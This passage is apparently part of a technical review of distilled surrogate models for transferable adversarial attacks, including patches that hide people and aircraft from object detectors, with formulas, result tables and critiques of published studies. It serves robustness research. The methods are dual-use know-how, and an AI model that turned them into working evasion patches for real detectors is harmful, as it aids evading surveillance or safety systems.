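This formula swaps the student and teacher relative to ordinary distillation, which changes what the student learns. Suppose two teachers give four classes the probabilities (0.80, 0.10, 0.09, 0.01) and (0.80, 0.10, 0.01, 0.09). The second class is the most likely mistake for both teachers, but their probabilities for the third and fourth differ. Ordinary distillation from both has its minimum at the plain average, (0.80, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05). The printed formula has its minimum at the geometric mean, rescaled to add up to 1, which is about (0.83, 0.10, 0.03, 0.03). This gives less probability to the mistakes that only one teacher rates as likely, while keeping the one that both do. If the training code follows the formula, this loss is better suited than the usual one to preserving the knowledge that the teachers share.

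### Conflicting gradients

Yang, Guo and colleagues also train the student to match its teachers' gradients. The full loss is

$$L=L_{\text{KD}}+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_x L_S-d\big\|_2^2,$$

where $\nabla_x L_S$ is the gradient of the student's classification loss with respect to the image, and $d$ combines the teachers' gradients. A plain sum of those gradients can work against one of the teachers. Suppose two teachers have gradients $g_1=(3,0)$ and $g_2=(-1,1)$. Their sum is $(2,1)$, and its dot product with $g_2$ is $-1$, so an attack in that direction would make the second teacher more accurate.

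The remedy comes from research on training one network for several tasks. When two gradients have a negative dot product, the method removes from each the part that opposes the other:

$$g_i\leftarrow g_i-\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{g_j\cdot g_j}\,g_j.$$

In the example, $g_1$ becomes $(1.5,1.5)$ and $g_2$ becomes $(0,1)$. Their sum, $(1.5,2.5)$, has a positive dot product with both original gradients, so a small step in that direction helps fool both teachers.

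The gradients of VGG-16, a convolutional network, conflicted with ConvMixer's on 45% of images, with Swin's on 50% and with MLP-Mixer's on 52%. Two unrelated directions have a negative dot product half the time by chance, so the models' gradients seem to be more unrelated than opposed. If they are nearly perpendicular, there is little conflict to remove.

The ablation fits this reading. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of ResNet-18 surrogates. Swin-T is a teacher, while VGG-16 and ViT-S are unseen models.

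| Training of the surrogate | VGG-16 | Swin-T | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 73.7 | 46.0 | 37.2 |
| Outputs only | 86.9 | 78.9 | 59.9 |
| Outputs and summed gradients | 87.7 | 81.4 | 61.5 |
| Outputs and adjusted gradients | 87.7 | 82.0 | 62.1 |

Matching the outputs brought nearly all of the improvement. Matching gradients added 1 to 3 points, and resolving the conflicts added less than 1.

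### Did it help to have several teachers?

Yang, Guo and colleagues didn't test a student with one teacher, but a comparison with Yang, Xiao and Yu's results suggests that the number or variety of teachers mattered. On CIFAR-10, Yang, Xiao and Yu gained about 1 point on DenseNet-121 from a single teacher's soft labels without CutMix. Yang, Guo and colleagues gained 13 points on VGG-16 and 23 on ViT-S from four teachers' outputs. The comparison is rough because the targets and attacks differ.

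The other comparison changes the mix of teachers. Attacks on DenseNet-121, which was never a teacher, succeeded 74.8% of the time when the surrogate was a ResNet-18 without distillation. Distilling from four convolutional teachers raised the rate to 81.9%, four teachers of other designs raised it to 82.8%, and two of each raised it to 88.4%. DenseNet-121 is convolutional, so the four convolutional teachers should have done best if similarity to the target were all that mattered.

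The student's architecture still limits transfer. When Yang, Guo and colleagues used Swin-T as the student, distillation raised its success rate on VGG-16 from 23% to 37%, about half of what an ordinary ResNet-18 achieved without a teacher.

### The student against the ensemble

The most useful comparison is with an ensemble attack on the same four teachers, again in per cent.

| Target | Ensemble | ResNet-18 student |
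|---|---|---|
| The four teachers, average | 95.4 | 80.8 |
| VGG-16 (unseen) | 82.7 | 87.7 |
| DenseNet-121 (unseen) | 74.1 | 88.4 |
| ConvMixer (unseen) | 87.8 | 81.7 |
| ViT-S (unseen) | 59.8 | 62.1 |

The student did worse than the ensemble on its teachers but better on three of the four unseen models, as the hypothesis predicts. It averaged 80.0% on the unseen models, compared with 76.1% for the ensemble. This is the best evidence that a student can be a better surrogate than the ensemble, not just one that needs less computation.

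The advantage over the ensemble is less certain than it looks, because most of it comes from DenseNet-121. The ensemble was a weak baseline there, doing no better than an ordinary ResNet-18 (74.8%). The ensemble attack, which averaged the four models' outputs equally, fooled Swin-T and MLP-Mixer almost every time but ResNet-50 only 84% of the time, so it probably wasn't optimized enough against the convolutional models. A more balanced ensemble might close the gap.

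Yang, Guo and colleagues also tried a VGG-16 student, which had the highest average on unseen models, 82.4%. One of those models was another VGG-16, on which it reached 95.7%. With that model excluded, the VGG-16 student averaged 78.0%, the ResNet-18 student 77.4% and the ensemble 73.9%.

### Two teachers and one target

Pradhan and colleagues used ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161 as teachers, ResNet-18 as the student and GoogLeNet as the target, all on CIFAR-10. One version of the student switched teachers every four passes through the training data. The other learned from both at once, weighted equally, which amounts to learning from their averaged probabilities. The table gives the success rates of one-step and ten-step attacks on GoogLeNet.

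| Surrogate | One step (%) | Ten steps (%) | Time for ten steps (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78 | 93 | 70 |
| DenseNet-161 | 76 | 91 | 140 |
| Both, as an ensemble | 77 | 96 | 201 |
| Student, alternating teachers | 86 | 95 | 33 |
| Student, both teachers at once | 83 | 93 | 32 |
| GoogLeNet itself (white-box) | 88 | 100 | 176 |

With ten steps, the alternating student came within a point of the ensemble in a sixth of the time. With one step, it beat the ensemble by 9 points and nearly matched the white-box attack.

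The ten-step results are too close to the maximum to separate the surrogates well. The attacks changed pixels by a root-mean-square average of about 25 on a 0–255 scale, three times the maximum change that Yang, Guo and colleagues allowed for any pixel. Almost any surrogate may succeed with changes that large.

The experiment also has no ResNet-18 trained without distillation. Every student learned from the teachers, some with hard labels too, so the student's advantage over the single teachers could come entirely from its architecture.

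Pradhan and colleagues trained students with different temperatures, label weights and learning rates, then reported those whose attacks transferred best to GoogLeNet, the model on which they measured success. An attacker without access to the target couldn't pick the best setting this way. Only two of the 16 settings in their full results beat the better teacher's 93%. The alternating students averaged 88% over their eight settings and the other students averaged 90%, and both averages were below those of both teachers.

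Raising the temperature from 1 to 5 lowered the ten-step success rate in all eight comparisons, by 1 to 10 points. The student's accuracy on clean images hardly changed, so a student can classify just as well and still be a worse surrogate. The lower success rate seems to contradict Yang, Xiao and Yu, who improved transfer by softening labels. But a higher temperature flattens the labels of all images, including easy ones, whereas the CutMix they used produces images that really are ambiguous. The loss in *Teach Me to Trick*, as printed, softens only the teacher's outputs, while Hinton and colleagues soften the student's as well, so the result may not hold for standard distillation.

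Pradhan and colleagues recommend adding hard labels, but their results don't clearly support this. In four comparisons at temperature 1, hard labels raised the ten-step success rate by 1 point once, made no difference once and lowered it by 2 points twice. Yang, Xiao and Yu found that mixing in hard labels steadily reduced transfer.

To explain why the student did so well with one step, Pradhan and colleagues mapped the models' decision boundaries around a photograph of a cat. The student's boundary nearly matched GoogLeNet's close to the photograph, but further away it no longer followed those of its teachers. This is only one photograph, but if the pattern is general, distillation may help less with patches, which replace pixels completely and so move far from the original image.

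### When distillation saves time

The 33 seconds for the attack don't include training the student. The attack takes ten steps on each of 10,000 images, or 100,000 passes through the student. Training for the maximum of 100 epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes 5 million passes, or about 27 minutes at the same speed, not counting the teachers. The student saves 168 seconds per 10,000 images attacked, so it would have to be used on about 100,000 images to make up for its training time.

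Matching gradients could make training far slower. Yang, Guo and colleagues report that a 30-step attack on 10,000 images takes 41 seconds with the student and 1,175 seconds with the ensemble. Their student trained for up to 600 epochs. If every epoch needs fresh gradients from all four teachers, computing those gradients alone would take about 33 hours, and the student would save time overall only after more than 100 such attacks. Storing the gradients would avoid most of this computation, but only if the training images stay exactly the same in every epoch.

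A patch is optimised once and then used on many images, so distilling a detector may never be worthwhile for someone who wants only one patch. It probably would be for a laboratory that makes hundreds of patches for a transfer matrix.

### When the target is the teacher

In *Model Mimic Attack*, Lukyanov, Perminov and colleagues (2024) distil the target itself. The attacker sends images to the target, trains a student on the probabilities it returns, attacks the student and tries the resulting image on the target. If the attack fails, the attacker adds the failed image and the target's probabilities for it to the student's training data and repeats the cycle. The only teacher is also the target, so this doesn't test transfer to a held-out model, but the paper proves that the attack eventually succeeds.

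The proof rests on four conditions:

- After each round, the student gives the same class as the target on all its training images, with every probability within $\varepsilon/4$ of the target's.
- The difference between the two models' outputs changes at a rate of at most $\beta$ around the original image, with the same $\beta$ in every round.
- In every round, the attacker can fool the new student while staying within a distance $\delta$ of the original image.
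- $\varepsilon$ is less than half the gap between the student's two highest probabilities on the attacked image.

The attacked images all lie in a bounded region, so eventually a new one, $z'$, must fall very close to an old one, $z$. The student that produced $z'$ had $z$ in its training data, so there it differs from the target by less than $\varepsilon/4$. At $z'$ the difference is therefore less than

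$$\frac{\varepsilon}{4}+\beta\,\|z'-z\|,$$

which is below $\varepsilon/2$ once the two images are close enough. This is too small to change the top class, so an image that fools the student also fools the target.

The third condition is a strong assumption. Some targets may have no adversarial example within $\delta$, and for them the conclusion is false, so at least one condition must fail. The theorem also requires soft labels and gives no limit on the number of rounds.

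*Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) sets a limit by shrinking the search region after each failure. The next attack must stay within a fixed fraction of the last distance between attacked images. If the fraction is one half, ten failures reduce that distance about a thousandfold. The method also works with hard labels, and Chistyakova and Pautov tested it on ImageNet against targets including vision transformers.

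The smallest students did best in the experiments by Lukyanov and colleagues. Successful attacks on a ResNet-50 took an average of 33 queries with a very small student, 530 with a ResNet-18 and 4,160 with a ResNet-34. But these students had to imitate the target only around one image. A patch has to work on many people in many scenes, so a student that is accurate only around a single photograph would be of little use for making one.

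### How a detector learns from another detector

A student classifier has one list of probabilities to copy, while a student detector has class scores, box positions and internal features. In simplified form, its loss is

$$L=L_{\text{labels}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{class}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{box}}+\lambda_3\sum_j M_j\,\big\|A(F^{S}_j)-F^{T}_j\big\|_2^2 .$$

The first term is the detector's ordinary training loss on human labels. $L_{\text{class}}$ compares the two detectors' class scores at each location, much as in a classifier. Nearly all locations contain background, so if every location counted equally, the student would mostly learn to copy the teacher's confidence that nothing is there.

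Box positions are harder to soften because a coordinate such as "412 pixels from the left" comes without less likely alternatives. $L_{\text{box}}$ can penalise the distance between the student's box and the teacher's, although the teacher's box may be wrong. Some newer detectors, including YOLOv8, predict a probability for each of several possible positions of every side of the box. The student can copy these probabilities as it copies class probabilities, including the teacher's uncertainty about where a blurred or hidden edge lies.

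In the last term, $F^S_j$ and $F^T_j$ are the student's and teacher's features at location $j$, and $A$ is a small extra layer that converts the student's features to the teacher's format. The mask $M_j$ selects the locations that matter, which in fine-grained feature imitation are those near objects. Channel-wise distillation doesn't use a mask. It turns each feature map into a probability distribution over the image, so the student learns where each feature is strongest and can ignore its absolute size. *Exploring Inconsistent Knowledge Distillation for Object Detection with Data Augmentation* (2022) cites both methods. Both are meant to make small detectors more accurate, but the temperature results suggest that a more accurate student isn't necessarily a better surrogate.

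### Why teachers with different heads are hard to combine

The outputs of two classifiers trained on the same ten classes correspond one to one, but the outputs of two detectors don't. The original YOLO ties each box to a grid cell, whereas the order of DETR's predictions has no fixed meaning. Even two teachers with the same grid may assign a person to different cells. If one scores cell A at 0.9 and cell B at 0, and the other does the reverse, both find the person. Their average gives each cell 0.45, so a student that reproduced this average exactly would miss the person at a threshold of 0.5.

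The scores also mean different things in different detectors, since only some compute objectness. A score of 0.3 can mean "probably not an object" in one and "an object, but probably not this class" in another.

One way round the problem is to use only the final boxes, which all detectors have in common. Li, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *MEAOD*, had to do this because they had only black-box access to the detectors they copied. Non-maximum suppression had already removed most of the raw predictions, so they treated the returned boxes as labels and trained the student with its usual loss. A student trained this way also learns the target's mistakes, so they filtered out low-confidence boxes and added missing objects that the student found consistently when they resized the image. They report an extraction performance of over 70% with 10,000 queries.

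*MEAOD* copies one detector at a time, as does the earlier work it builds on, *Imitated Detectors* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2022). The same approach could merge the boxes of several teachers, but each returned box has only one class and one score, so the student never receives the probabilities of the other classes. Those probabilities accounted for most of the gain in the classifier studies.

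An attacker who owns all the teachers has better options. They can match boxes from different teachers by overlap before non-maximum suppression, then average the class probabilities for each match. Alternatively, they can train the student to copy the teachers' features and ignore their heads, with a separate conversion layer for each teacher.

Copying features has a drawback for transfer because a large student with separate conversion layers can store the features unique to each teacher separately, without having to find what the teachers share. Ding and colleagues found that detectors' features differ from those of classifiers, so success with distilled classifiers is weak evidence that the method would work for patches.

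### Small students and large surrogates

Under the hypothesis, a small student should work better because it can't learn all its teachers' quirks. But Bayer and colleagues found that patches from larger YOLO models usually transfer better, so distilling large detectors into a small one could reduce transfer more than it improves it.

Classifier results are mixed on how much the choice of student matters. Yang, Guo and colleagues found no advantage in a larger student, with a ResNet-18 averaging 80.0% on unseen models and a ResNet-50 averaging 79.4%. In the study by Yang, Xiao and Yu, students with different architectures differed widely even though they shared a ResNet-18 teacher. MobileNetV2 averaged 72%, ResNet-18 78% and DenseNet-121 90%. These networks differ in much more than size, so the results don't show that bigger students are better.

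Lapid and colleagues found that the small detector Tiny-YOLOv4 was a good surrogate. Their patch for it transferred better to Tiny-YOLOv3 and YOLOv5s than their other patches did. Both targets are also small YOLO models, so the result may reflect similarity between small detectors more than a general advantage of small surrogates.

A student as large as one of its teachers would still save time, because it would replace several passes with one. In the ensemble comparison by Yang, Guo and colleagues, the attack took 124 seconds with the ResNet-50 student, about a ninth of the ensemble's time. A fairly large student is the sensible choice for a first test on detectors, with a small one from the same family alongside it.

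### The missing experiment

The most recent work on transferable patches doesn't test distillation. Zhu and colleagues fit their patch to the detectors directly, Yan and colleagues change the loss, and the distillation that Liu and colleagues use goes from one patch to another. A direct test would compare patches made with the following surrogates, using the same patch loss, images and number of steps:

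| Surrogate | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|
| Student architecture, trained on human labels only | The effect of the architecture |
| Same student, one teacher | The effect of soft labels |
| Same student, several teachers | The effect of combining teachers |
| Each teacher alone | Whether the student beats its sources |
| All teachers as a balanced ensemble | Whether distillation beats the obvious alternative |

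The first comparison is essential because sharing a backbone strongly affects transfer between detectors. If patches optimized against a student with a ResNet-50 backbone transfer well to other detectors with that backbone, the shared backbone alone may explain the result. All the students should have the same starting weights, training images and training time.

The ensemble needs sensible weights, since an unbalanced one would make the student look better than it is. It also needs the same access to the targets as the student, because querying a target can make an attack much more successful. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), an attack that used two surrogates to make objects vanish fooled RetinaNet on 27% of images at the first attempt, and on 81% after the attacker adjusted it using an average of 8.5 queries per image. A test of pure transfer should give neither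 the student nor the ensemble such feedback.

The targets should include whole detector families that contributed no teacher. One rotation could use YOLO and Faster R-CNN models as teachers and DETR-type models as targets, and the next could hold out YOLO. Detectors from different families can share a backbone, so some targets should also have backbones that no teacher or student uses. Researchers should tune the temperature and other settings on a separate detector that is neither a teacher nor a target. This would avoid the selection problem in *Teach Me to Trick*.

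Each surrogate would need several patches and, for the students, several independent training runs. Suppose each method's results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points. With ten independent runs of each method, the standard error of the difference between two methods would be about 1.8 points. An advantage of 4 points, about what Yang, Guo and colleagues found over the ensemble, would then be barely detectable. Ten patches from one student wouldn't count as ten independent runs, because they would all share that student's peculiarities.

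The tests also need grey, white and noise patches as controls, and a patch made directly on each target for comparison. Wu and colleagues also made patches for buses and horses, and repeating the comparison with a second class would show whether the result is specific to people. With full access to all the detectors, the researchers could also measure the cosine similarity between the student's gradient and each target's gradient inside the patch. If distillation works by keeping what the teachers share, this similarity should rise as transfer improves.

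The best patches from every surrogate then need to be printed and tested with the same people, positions and lighting, because simulated transfer may not predict physical transfer. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), patches made for Faster R-CNN and tested across detectors lowered confidence by an average of 39.1% when they were made and tested digitally, and by 52.4% when both steps were physical. A student's advantage of a few points in simulation could easily disappear or grow in physical tests.

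## Can a strong patch be used to teach a weaker one?

Patch-to-patch distillation works within a single detector, so it avoids the problem of combining detectors with different heads. In both published versions, the student patch has a limit that the teacher patch doesn't. Liu and colleagues restrict the student's colours. Yang, Li and colleagues restrict its size, so that a few small patches can replace one large one on an aircraft (*Spatially Adaptive and Distillation-Enhanced Mini-Patch Attacks for Remote Sensing Image Object Detection*, 2025).

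### Limiting the colours

Liu and colleagues sort the pixels in photographs of the surroundings into clusters of similar colour, and the cluster centres become the student's palette. Every pixel of the patch then has to take one palette colour. A hard choice like this gives the optimiser no useful gradient, because a small change in the underlying numbers usually leaves the choice unchanged. They therefore use a soft version, in which the colour of a pixel is

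$$\sum_i c_i\,\frac{\exp\big((g_i+\log p_i)/\omega\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((g_j+\log p_j)/\omega\big)}.$$

Here $c_i$ is a palette colour, $p_i$ its current probability at that pixel, $g_i$ random noise and $\omega$ a temperature. Suppose three colours have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and ignore the noise. At a temperature of 0.5, the pixel mixes them at about 66%, 24% and 11%. At 0.1, it is more than 99% the first colour. A low temperature therefore keeps the patch close to its palette while still giving a gradient.

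### The feature-difference loss

The teacher is an AdvPatch. Liu and colleagues compare the activations that the two patches produce in the layer just before the predictions. Most of those activations describe background, so they weight each location by a mask. At each location, they take the detection score $s$ and set it to zero if it is below a threshold $\theta$:

$$m=\begin{cases}s & \text{if } s>\theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases},\qquad M=|m_{\text{teacher}}-m_{\text{student}}|.$$

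In the loss, $M$, resized to fit the feature layer, multiplies the difference between the two sets of activations. With a threshold of 0.25, four possible locations would get these weights:

| Score under the teacher | Score under the student | Weight $M$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The mask is meant for the case in the top row, where the teacher hides the person and the student doesn't, so the student can learn from the teacher. In the third row, both scores are already below the threshold, so the student gets no further guidance. The bottom row shows a flaw, because the loss pulls the student's features towards those of a detected person even though the student hides the person better than the teacher does. This should rarely matter if the teacher is stronger almost everywhere.

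The total objective adds this loss to the patch's own attack loss:

$$L_{\text{total}}=\sum\big(\lambda_1\,\hat b_{\text{cls}}+\lambda_2\,\hat b_{\text{obj}}+\lambda_3\,\mathrm{IoU}(\hat b_{\text{pos}},b_{\text{pos}})\big)+\beta\,L_{\text{distill}}.$$

The terms in the sum are the predicted class probability, the objectness and the overlap between the predicted box and the true one, and the student lowers all three. Raising $\beta$ makes the student look more like the teacher. Liu and colleagues found that this strengthens the attack up to a point, then weakens it. That makes sense, because a patch with a few dull colours can't fully reproduce the teacher's features, and pushing it too far towards them interferes with hiding the person.

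### Did the attack improve by 20%?

Liu and colleagues made their patch on YOLOv2 and tested it on INRIA Person. They treat AdvCaT, a camouflage pattern they optimised in the same palette, as the version without distillation. NatPatch and DAP are natural-looking patches from other researchers. The table gives mAP50.

| Patch | YOLOv2 (white-box) | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
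| Plain grey | 68.46 | 86.13 | 80.04 | 78.48 |
| Plain white | 65.02 | 85.94 | 78.71 | 80.76 |
| NatPatch | 28.15 | 47.87 | 49.43 | 64.30 |
| DAP | 27.74 | 52.60 | 49.24 | 68.61 |
| AdvCaT | 28.85 | 61.68 | 51.47 | 73.53 |
| Distilled patch | 21.46 | 45.46 | 41.24 | 67.12 |

The claimed improvement over AdvCaT is more than 20% on both white-box and black-box detectors. The claim holds on YOLOv2, where mAP is 26% lower with the distilled patch than with AdvCaT. On the three held-out detectors, average mAP is 62.23 with AdvCaT and 51.27 with the distilled patch, a reduction of about 18%. The reduction is 26% on YOLOv3, 20% on YOLOv5 and only 9% on Faster R-CNN, where NatPatch does better than the distilled patch.

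These percentages depend on how much accuracy the detector has left, so they don't measure the patch's contribution well. A better measure is the harm it does beyond that of the strongest plain patch. On YOLOv2 this rises from 36.2 points with AdvCaT to 43.6 with the distilled patch, a gain of a fifth. It rises from 24.3 to 40.5 on YOLOv3, from 27.2 to 37.5 on YOLOv5, and from 5.0 to 11.4 on Faster R-CNN. Transfer therefore improved proportionally more than white-box strength did. If distillation caused all of this, it improved transfer more than its objective gives reason to expect.

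### AdvCaT as the undistilled version

There are other possible causes, because AdvCaT differs in more than its lack of a teacher. In *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023) designed AdvCaT for whole outfits and optimised it on 3D models of people. Liu and colleagues made a flat version for their comparison.

In Hu and colleagues' original method, each colour has a set of control points, and a pixel is more likely to take a colour the closer it lies to one of that colour's points. The optimiser mostly moves these points, which produces the irregular polygons of ordinary camouflage. Liu and colleagues' student has separate probabilities for every pixel, so its shapes can be much finer. Hu and colleagues' loss is also narrower, lowering the "person" score of only the box that best overlaps the true one.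 If the flat version kept these features, some of the distilled patch's advantage comes from its finer shapes and broader loss.

The ablation doesn't settle this, because it reuses AdvCaT as the case without distillation. A cleaner control would be the same student with $\beta$ set to zero.

Another ablation compares four ways of building the mask. Selecting locations by class score left YOLOv2 at 20.80 and Faster R-CNN at 31.14, while selecting them by objectness left the detectors at 21.13 and 59.51. These are probably white-box results, since both Faster R-CNN scores are much lower than the transfer result of 67.12. The choice between class score and objectness makes little difference on YOLOv2 but a large one on Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector whose objectness scores belong to its region proposals. The ablation doesn't include a result without a mask, so it shows which mask works best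 but not whether masking helps.

To test printed patches, Liu and colleagues had pedestrians carry them indoors and outdoors. They report that their patch deceived YOLOv3 more effectively than NatPatch, DAP and AdvCaT did, but they give no success rates in the text and don't say which detector they used to make the printed patches. They judged by eye that the patch blends in, whereas Hu and colleagues asked people to rate how natural their adversarial clothes looked.

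### The missing teacher

The results table has no row for the teacher, so it doesn't show how much of the teacher's transfer the student recovers. The nearest substitute is in *CAPGen* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which appeared a month earlier and shares three authors with the distillation paper. Its AdvPatch for YOLOv2 left an mAP50 of 10.29 on YOLOv2, 64.60 on YOLOv3, 57.80 on a small YOLOv5 and 35.57 on Faster R-CNN.

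If that patch stood in for the teacher, distillation would have closed about 40% of the gap between AdvCaT and the teacher on YOLOv2, and 17% on Faster R-CNN. On YOLOv3 and YOLOv5, however, the student would be 17 to 19 points stronger than its teacher. That is possible, but a difference between the two test setups is more likely. Faster R-CNN scored 28.43 against NatPatch (which Li and colleagues call NAP) in Li and colleagues' tests with YOLOv2 as surrogate, but 64.30 in the distillation paper. With discrepancies of that size, one study's results can't substitute for results missing from the other.

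### Recolouring the strong patch

Li and colleagues also tried a much simpler way of using a strong patch, replacing the colours of an AdvPatch with three fixed ones while keeping its pattern. They compared this recoloured patch with one optimised directly in the same three colours. The table gives mAP50 on INRIA Person, with held-out scores averaged over the five detectors other than the surrogate.

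| Surrogate | On surrogate: direct | On surrogate: recoloured | On surrogate: unlimited | Held-out: direct | Held-out: recoloured | Held-out: unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 35.5 | 14.4 | 10.3 | 75.8 | 56.5 | 57.9 |
| YOLOv3 | 54.1 | 39.3 | 33.7 | 67.6 | 51.4 | 47.3 |
| YOLOv4 | 63.1 | 18.2 | 15.5 | 72.5 | 42.0 | 43.3 |
| YOLOv5s | 71.5 | 32.7 | 31.6 | 77.2 | 59.7 | 53.9 |
| YOLOv5m | 47.0 | 22.6 | 19.8 | 56.9 | 34.2 | 31.6 |
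| Faster R-CNN | 17.0 | 9.8 | 6.5 | 70.5 | 72.2 | 69.2 |

The recoloured patch is limited to the same three colours as the directly optimised one but is far stronger on all six surrogates. Direct optimisation therefore missed a strong patch that the colour limit allowed. Poor optimisation caused most of the loss in strength that had seemed to come from the limit.

If the search always found the best patch within the limit, adding a distillation term couldn't lower the attack loss, and would usually raise it a little because the patch would also be optimized for a second goal. A teacher can therefore help on the training images only when the search without it fails to find the best patch. Liu and colleagues' training curves are consistent with this, because the loss with distillation ends up well below the loss without it, though their undistilled version also differs in the ways described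 above.

Liu and colleagues didn't test a recoloured teacher against their student. It is the obvious baseline, since recolouring takes no further optimisation.

It may not always work, though. Li and colleagues picked their colours at random, and one set contains a vivid green and a strong purple. Those colours preserve plenty of contrast, but three similar browns from a real hillside might not. The attack generally got stronger when they allowed more colours.

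Li and colleagues conclude that the pattern matters more than the colours, but the results in *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* suggest that the two depend on each other. Swapping one camouflage palette for another made the paper's optimised patterns about as weak as random ones, and altering a single colour raised the detector's AP by up to 0.17.

The two studies may conflict because some colour swaps reverse light and dark. Li and colleagues define a pattern by whether each pixel is brighter or darker than its neighbours, so a swap that turns a light colour dark and a dark one light reverses part of the pattern even though the shapes stay the same. This is only a guess, because the studies also used different detectors and different kinds of pattern. But if recolouring does fail for realistic palettes, distillation has a clearer purpose, because it can produce a new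 arrangement that suits the student's colours.

### Large teachers for small patches

Yang, Li and colleagues attack detectors that find aircraft in overhead images. A single patch big enough to hide a large aircraft would be unwieldy, so they use several small ones. Their method, SDMPA, chooses positions based on which parts of the aircraft most influence the detector. For each position, it optimises a large teacher patch and then a small student patch.

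They compare what the detector outputs under the two patches, where Liu and colleagues compare its internal features. The loss has three parts:

$$L_{\text{distill}}=\lambda_{\text{conf}}L_{\text{conf}}+\lambda_{\text{cls}}L_{\text{cls}}+\lambda_{\text{bbox}}L_{\text{bbox}}.$$

To calculate the loss, they pair up boxes that overlap in the two sets of predictions. For each pair, $L_{\text{conf}}$ is the difference between the square roots of the two confidence scores. The square root magnifies differences between low scores, so 0.10 and 0.05 end up 0.09 apart, while 0.90 and 0.85 end up only 0.03 apart. If a box appears under the student but has no counterpart under the teacher, the loss pushes its confidence towards zero.

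$L_{\text{cls}}$ compares class probabilities at a raised temperature, as Hinton and colleagues did with classifiers. $L_{\text{bbox}}$ compares box positions using a variant of IoU that also accounts for the distance between boxes that don't overlap. The student minimises this combined loss together with its own attack loss and two penalties on the patch's appearance.

On RSOD, a set of aerial images, SDMPA used three patches that each covered 3% of an aircraft's box and reached an attack success rate of 88.3% on YOLOv5n, the smallest of the six detectors. The best rival, APPA, reached 71.3% with a single patch of the same total area. SDMPA had the highest success rate for all six detectors on both datasets, although its lead on YOLOv5l with RSOD was only 0.1 percentage points.

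The success rate counts every aircraft that the detector fails to identify correctly, including any it would have missed without a patch. On MAR20, the other dataset, the detectors must also distinguish 20 types of aircraft. If labelling an aircraft as the wrong type counts as a miss, some of the successes there are aircraft that the detector still found. Yang, Li and colleagues include no plain patches for comparison, so it is also unknown how much covering 9% of the box harms detection by itself.

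### How much does the teacher add?

Their ablation is more informative than Liu and colleagues' because it compares the same method with and without distillation. It used YOLOv5l on MAR20, and the patches together covered 5% of the target regardless of their number. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Chosen positions | Distillation | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | 4 patches | 5 patches |
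|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 61.0 | 65.9 | 63.5 | 60.9 | 65.0 |
| No | Yes | 63.6 | 67.5 | 70.1 | 64.6 | 67.3 |
| Yes | No | 72.1 | 78.6 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 78.4 |
| Yes | Yes | 74.5 | 83.3 | 82.5 | 86.5 | 83.7 |

Distillation helped in all ten comparisons, by 1.6 to 8.6 points and by 4 on average. Choosing the patch positions helped by nearly 15 points on average, so SDMPA's lead over other methods comes much more from patch placement than from distillation.

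Yang, Li and colleagues suggest that more patches mean more numbers to optimise together, so the search more easily gets stuck in a poor solution unless a teacher guides it. This explanation of the gain fits the recolouring results. They point out that adding a fourth patch lowers the success rate without distillation but raises it with the full method. But the full method gets worse again with a fifth patch, and distillation without chosen positions loses 5.5 points at the fourth. Swings of this size between neighbouring settings make the individual gains hard to trust, even if the overall direction is clear.

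A separate test removed parts of the distillation loss. Without distillation, the success rate was 81.8%. Adding only the class term raised it to 87.5%, only the confidence term to 84.8%, and only the box term to 83.5%. The class and confidence terms together gave 88.0%, but adding the box term to them lowered it to 84.8%. Yang, Li and colleagues suggest that the box term conflicts with the aim of the attack because it trains the student to reproduce a misplaced box instead of making the box disappear.

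Class scores gave the most useful guidance in both studies, even though both aim to hide objects. In contrast, when Thys and colleagues attacked YOLOv2 directly, lowering objectness worked best. A score that is a poor attack target may still carry useful information about how another patch succeeded, much as a teacher classifier's probabilities for the wrong classes help a student classifier learn.

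Teachers about twice as large as the student gave the best results, and ratios from 1.75 to 2.75 worked well. The student gains little from a smaller teacher, which isn't much stronger than the student itself, while a much larger one changes the detector's output in ways the student can't reproduce. Liu and colleagues' finding that too high a $\beta$ weakens the attack may have a similar cause.

### Transfer between aerial detectors

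Yang, Li and colleagues also report a transfer matrix for six detectors, using four small patches per aircraft with a total area of 8%. An extract, with the surrogate in the rows and success rates in per cent:

| Patches made on | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5l | YOLOv8 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 91.4 | 89.8 | 82.5 | 92.0 |
| YOLOv5l | 92.9 | 89.2 | 84.7 | 97.8 |
| YOLOv8 | 86.4 | 81.2 | 82.3 | 92.6 |
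| Faster R-CNN | 83.5 | 76.1 | 72.8 | 95.8 |

The paper attributes this strong transfer to distillation, but the matrix includes no undistilled patches for comparison. Oddly, each of the six detectors was more vulnerable to at least one set of patches made on another detector than to its own set. If the patches depended on weaknesses specific to a surrogate, each detector should be most vulnerable to its own.

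The harm could come largely from where the patches are placed, since covering the parts of an aircraft that detectors rely on may work on any detector, whatever the patches look like. The detectors were also trained on the same aerial images, which probably makes them more alike. Testing plain grey squares in the same four positions would show how much of the transfer comes from the pattern, and testing undistilled patches there would show how much comes from the teacher.

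A printed test on a scale model of a transport aircraft has a similar limitation. YOLOv5l still detected the aircraft with one large patch (confidence 0.52) and with shrunken copies of that patch in the chosen positions (0.32). It missed the aircraft with the distilled patches, including when they were rotated by 45 degrees. Yang, Li and colleagues count the shrunken copies as a failure, but 0.32 would have counted as a success under the 0.4 threshold they used in their digital tests. They report one result for each arrangement and none for undistilled small patches, so the test can't show what distillation contributed in print.

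### When would a better student also transfer better?

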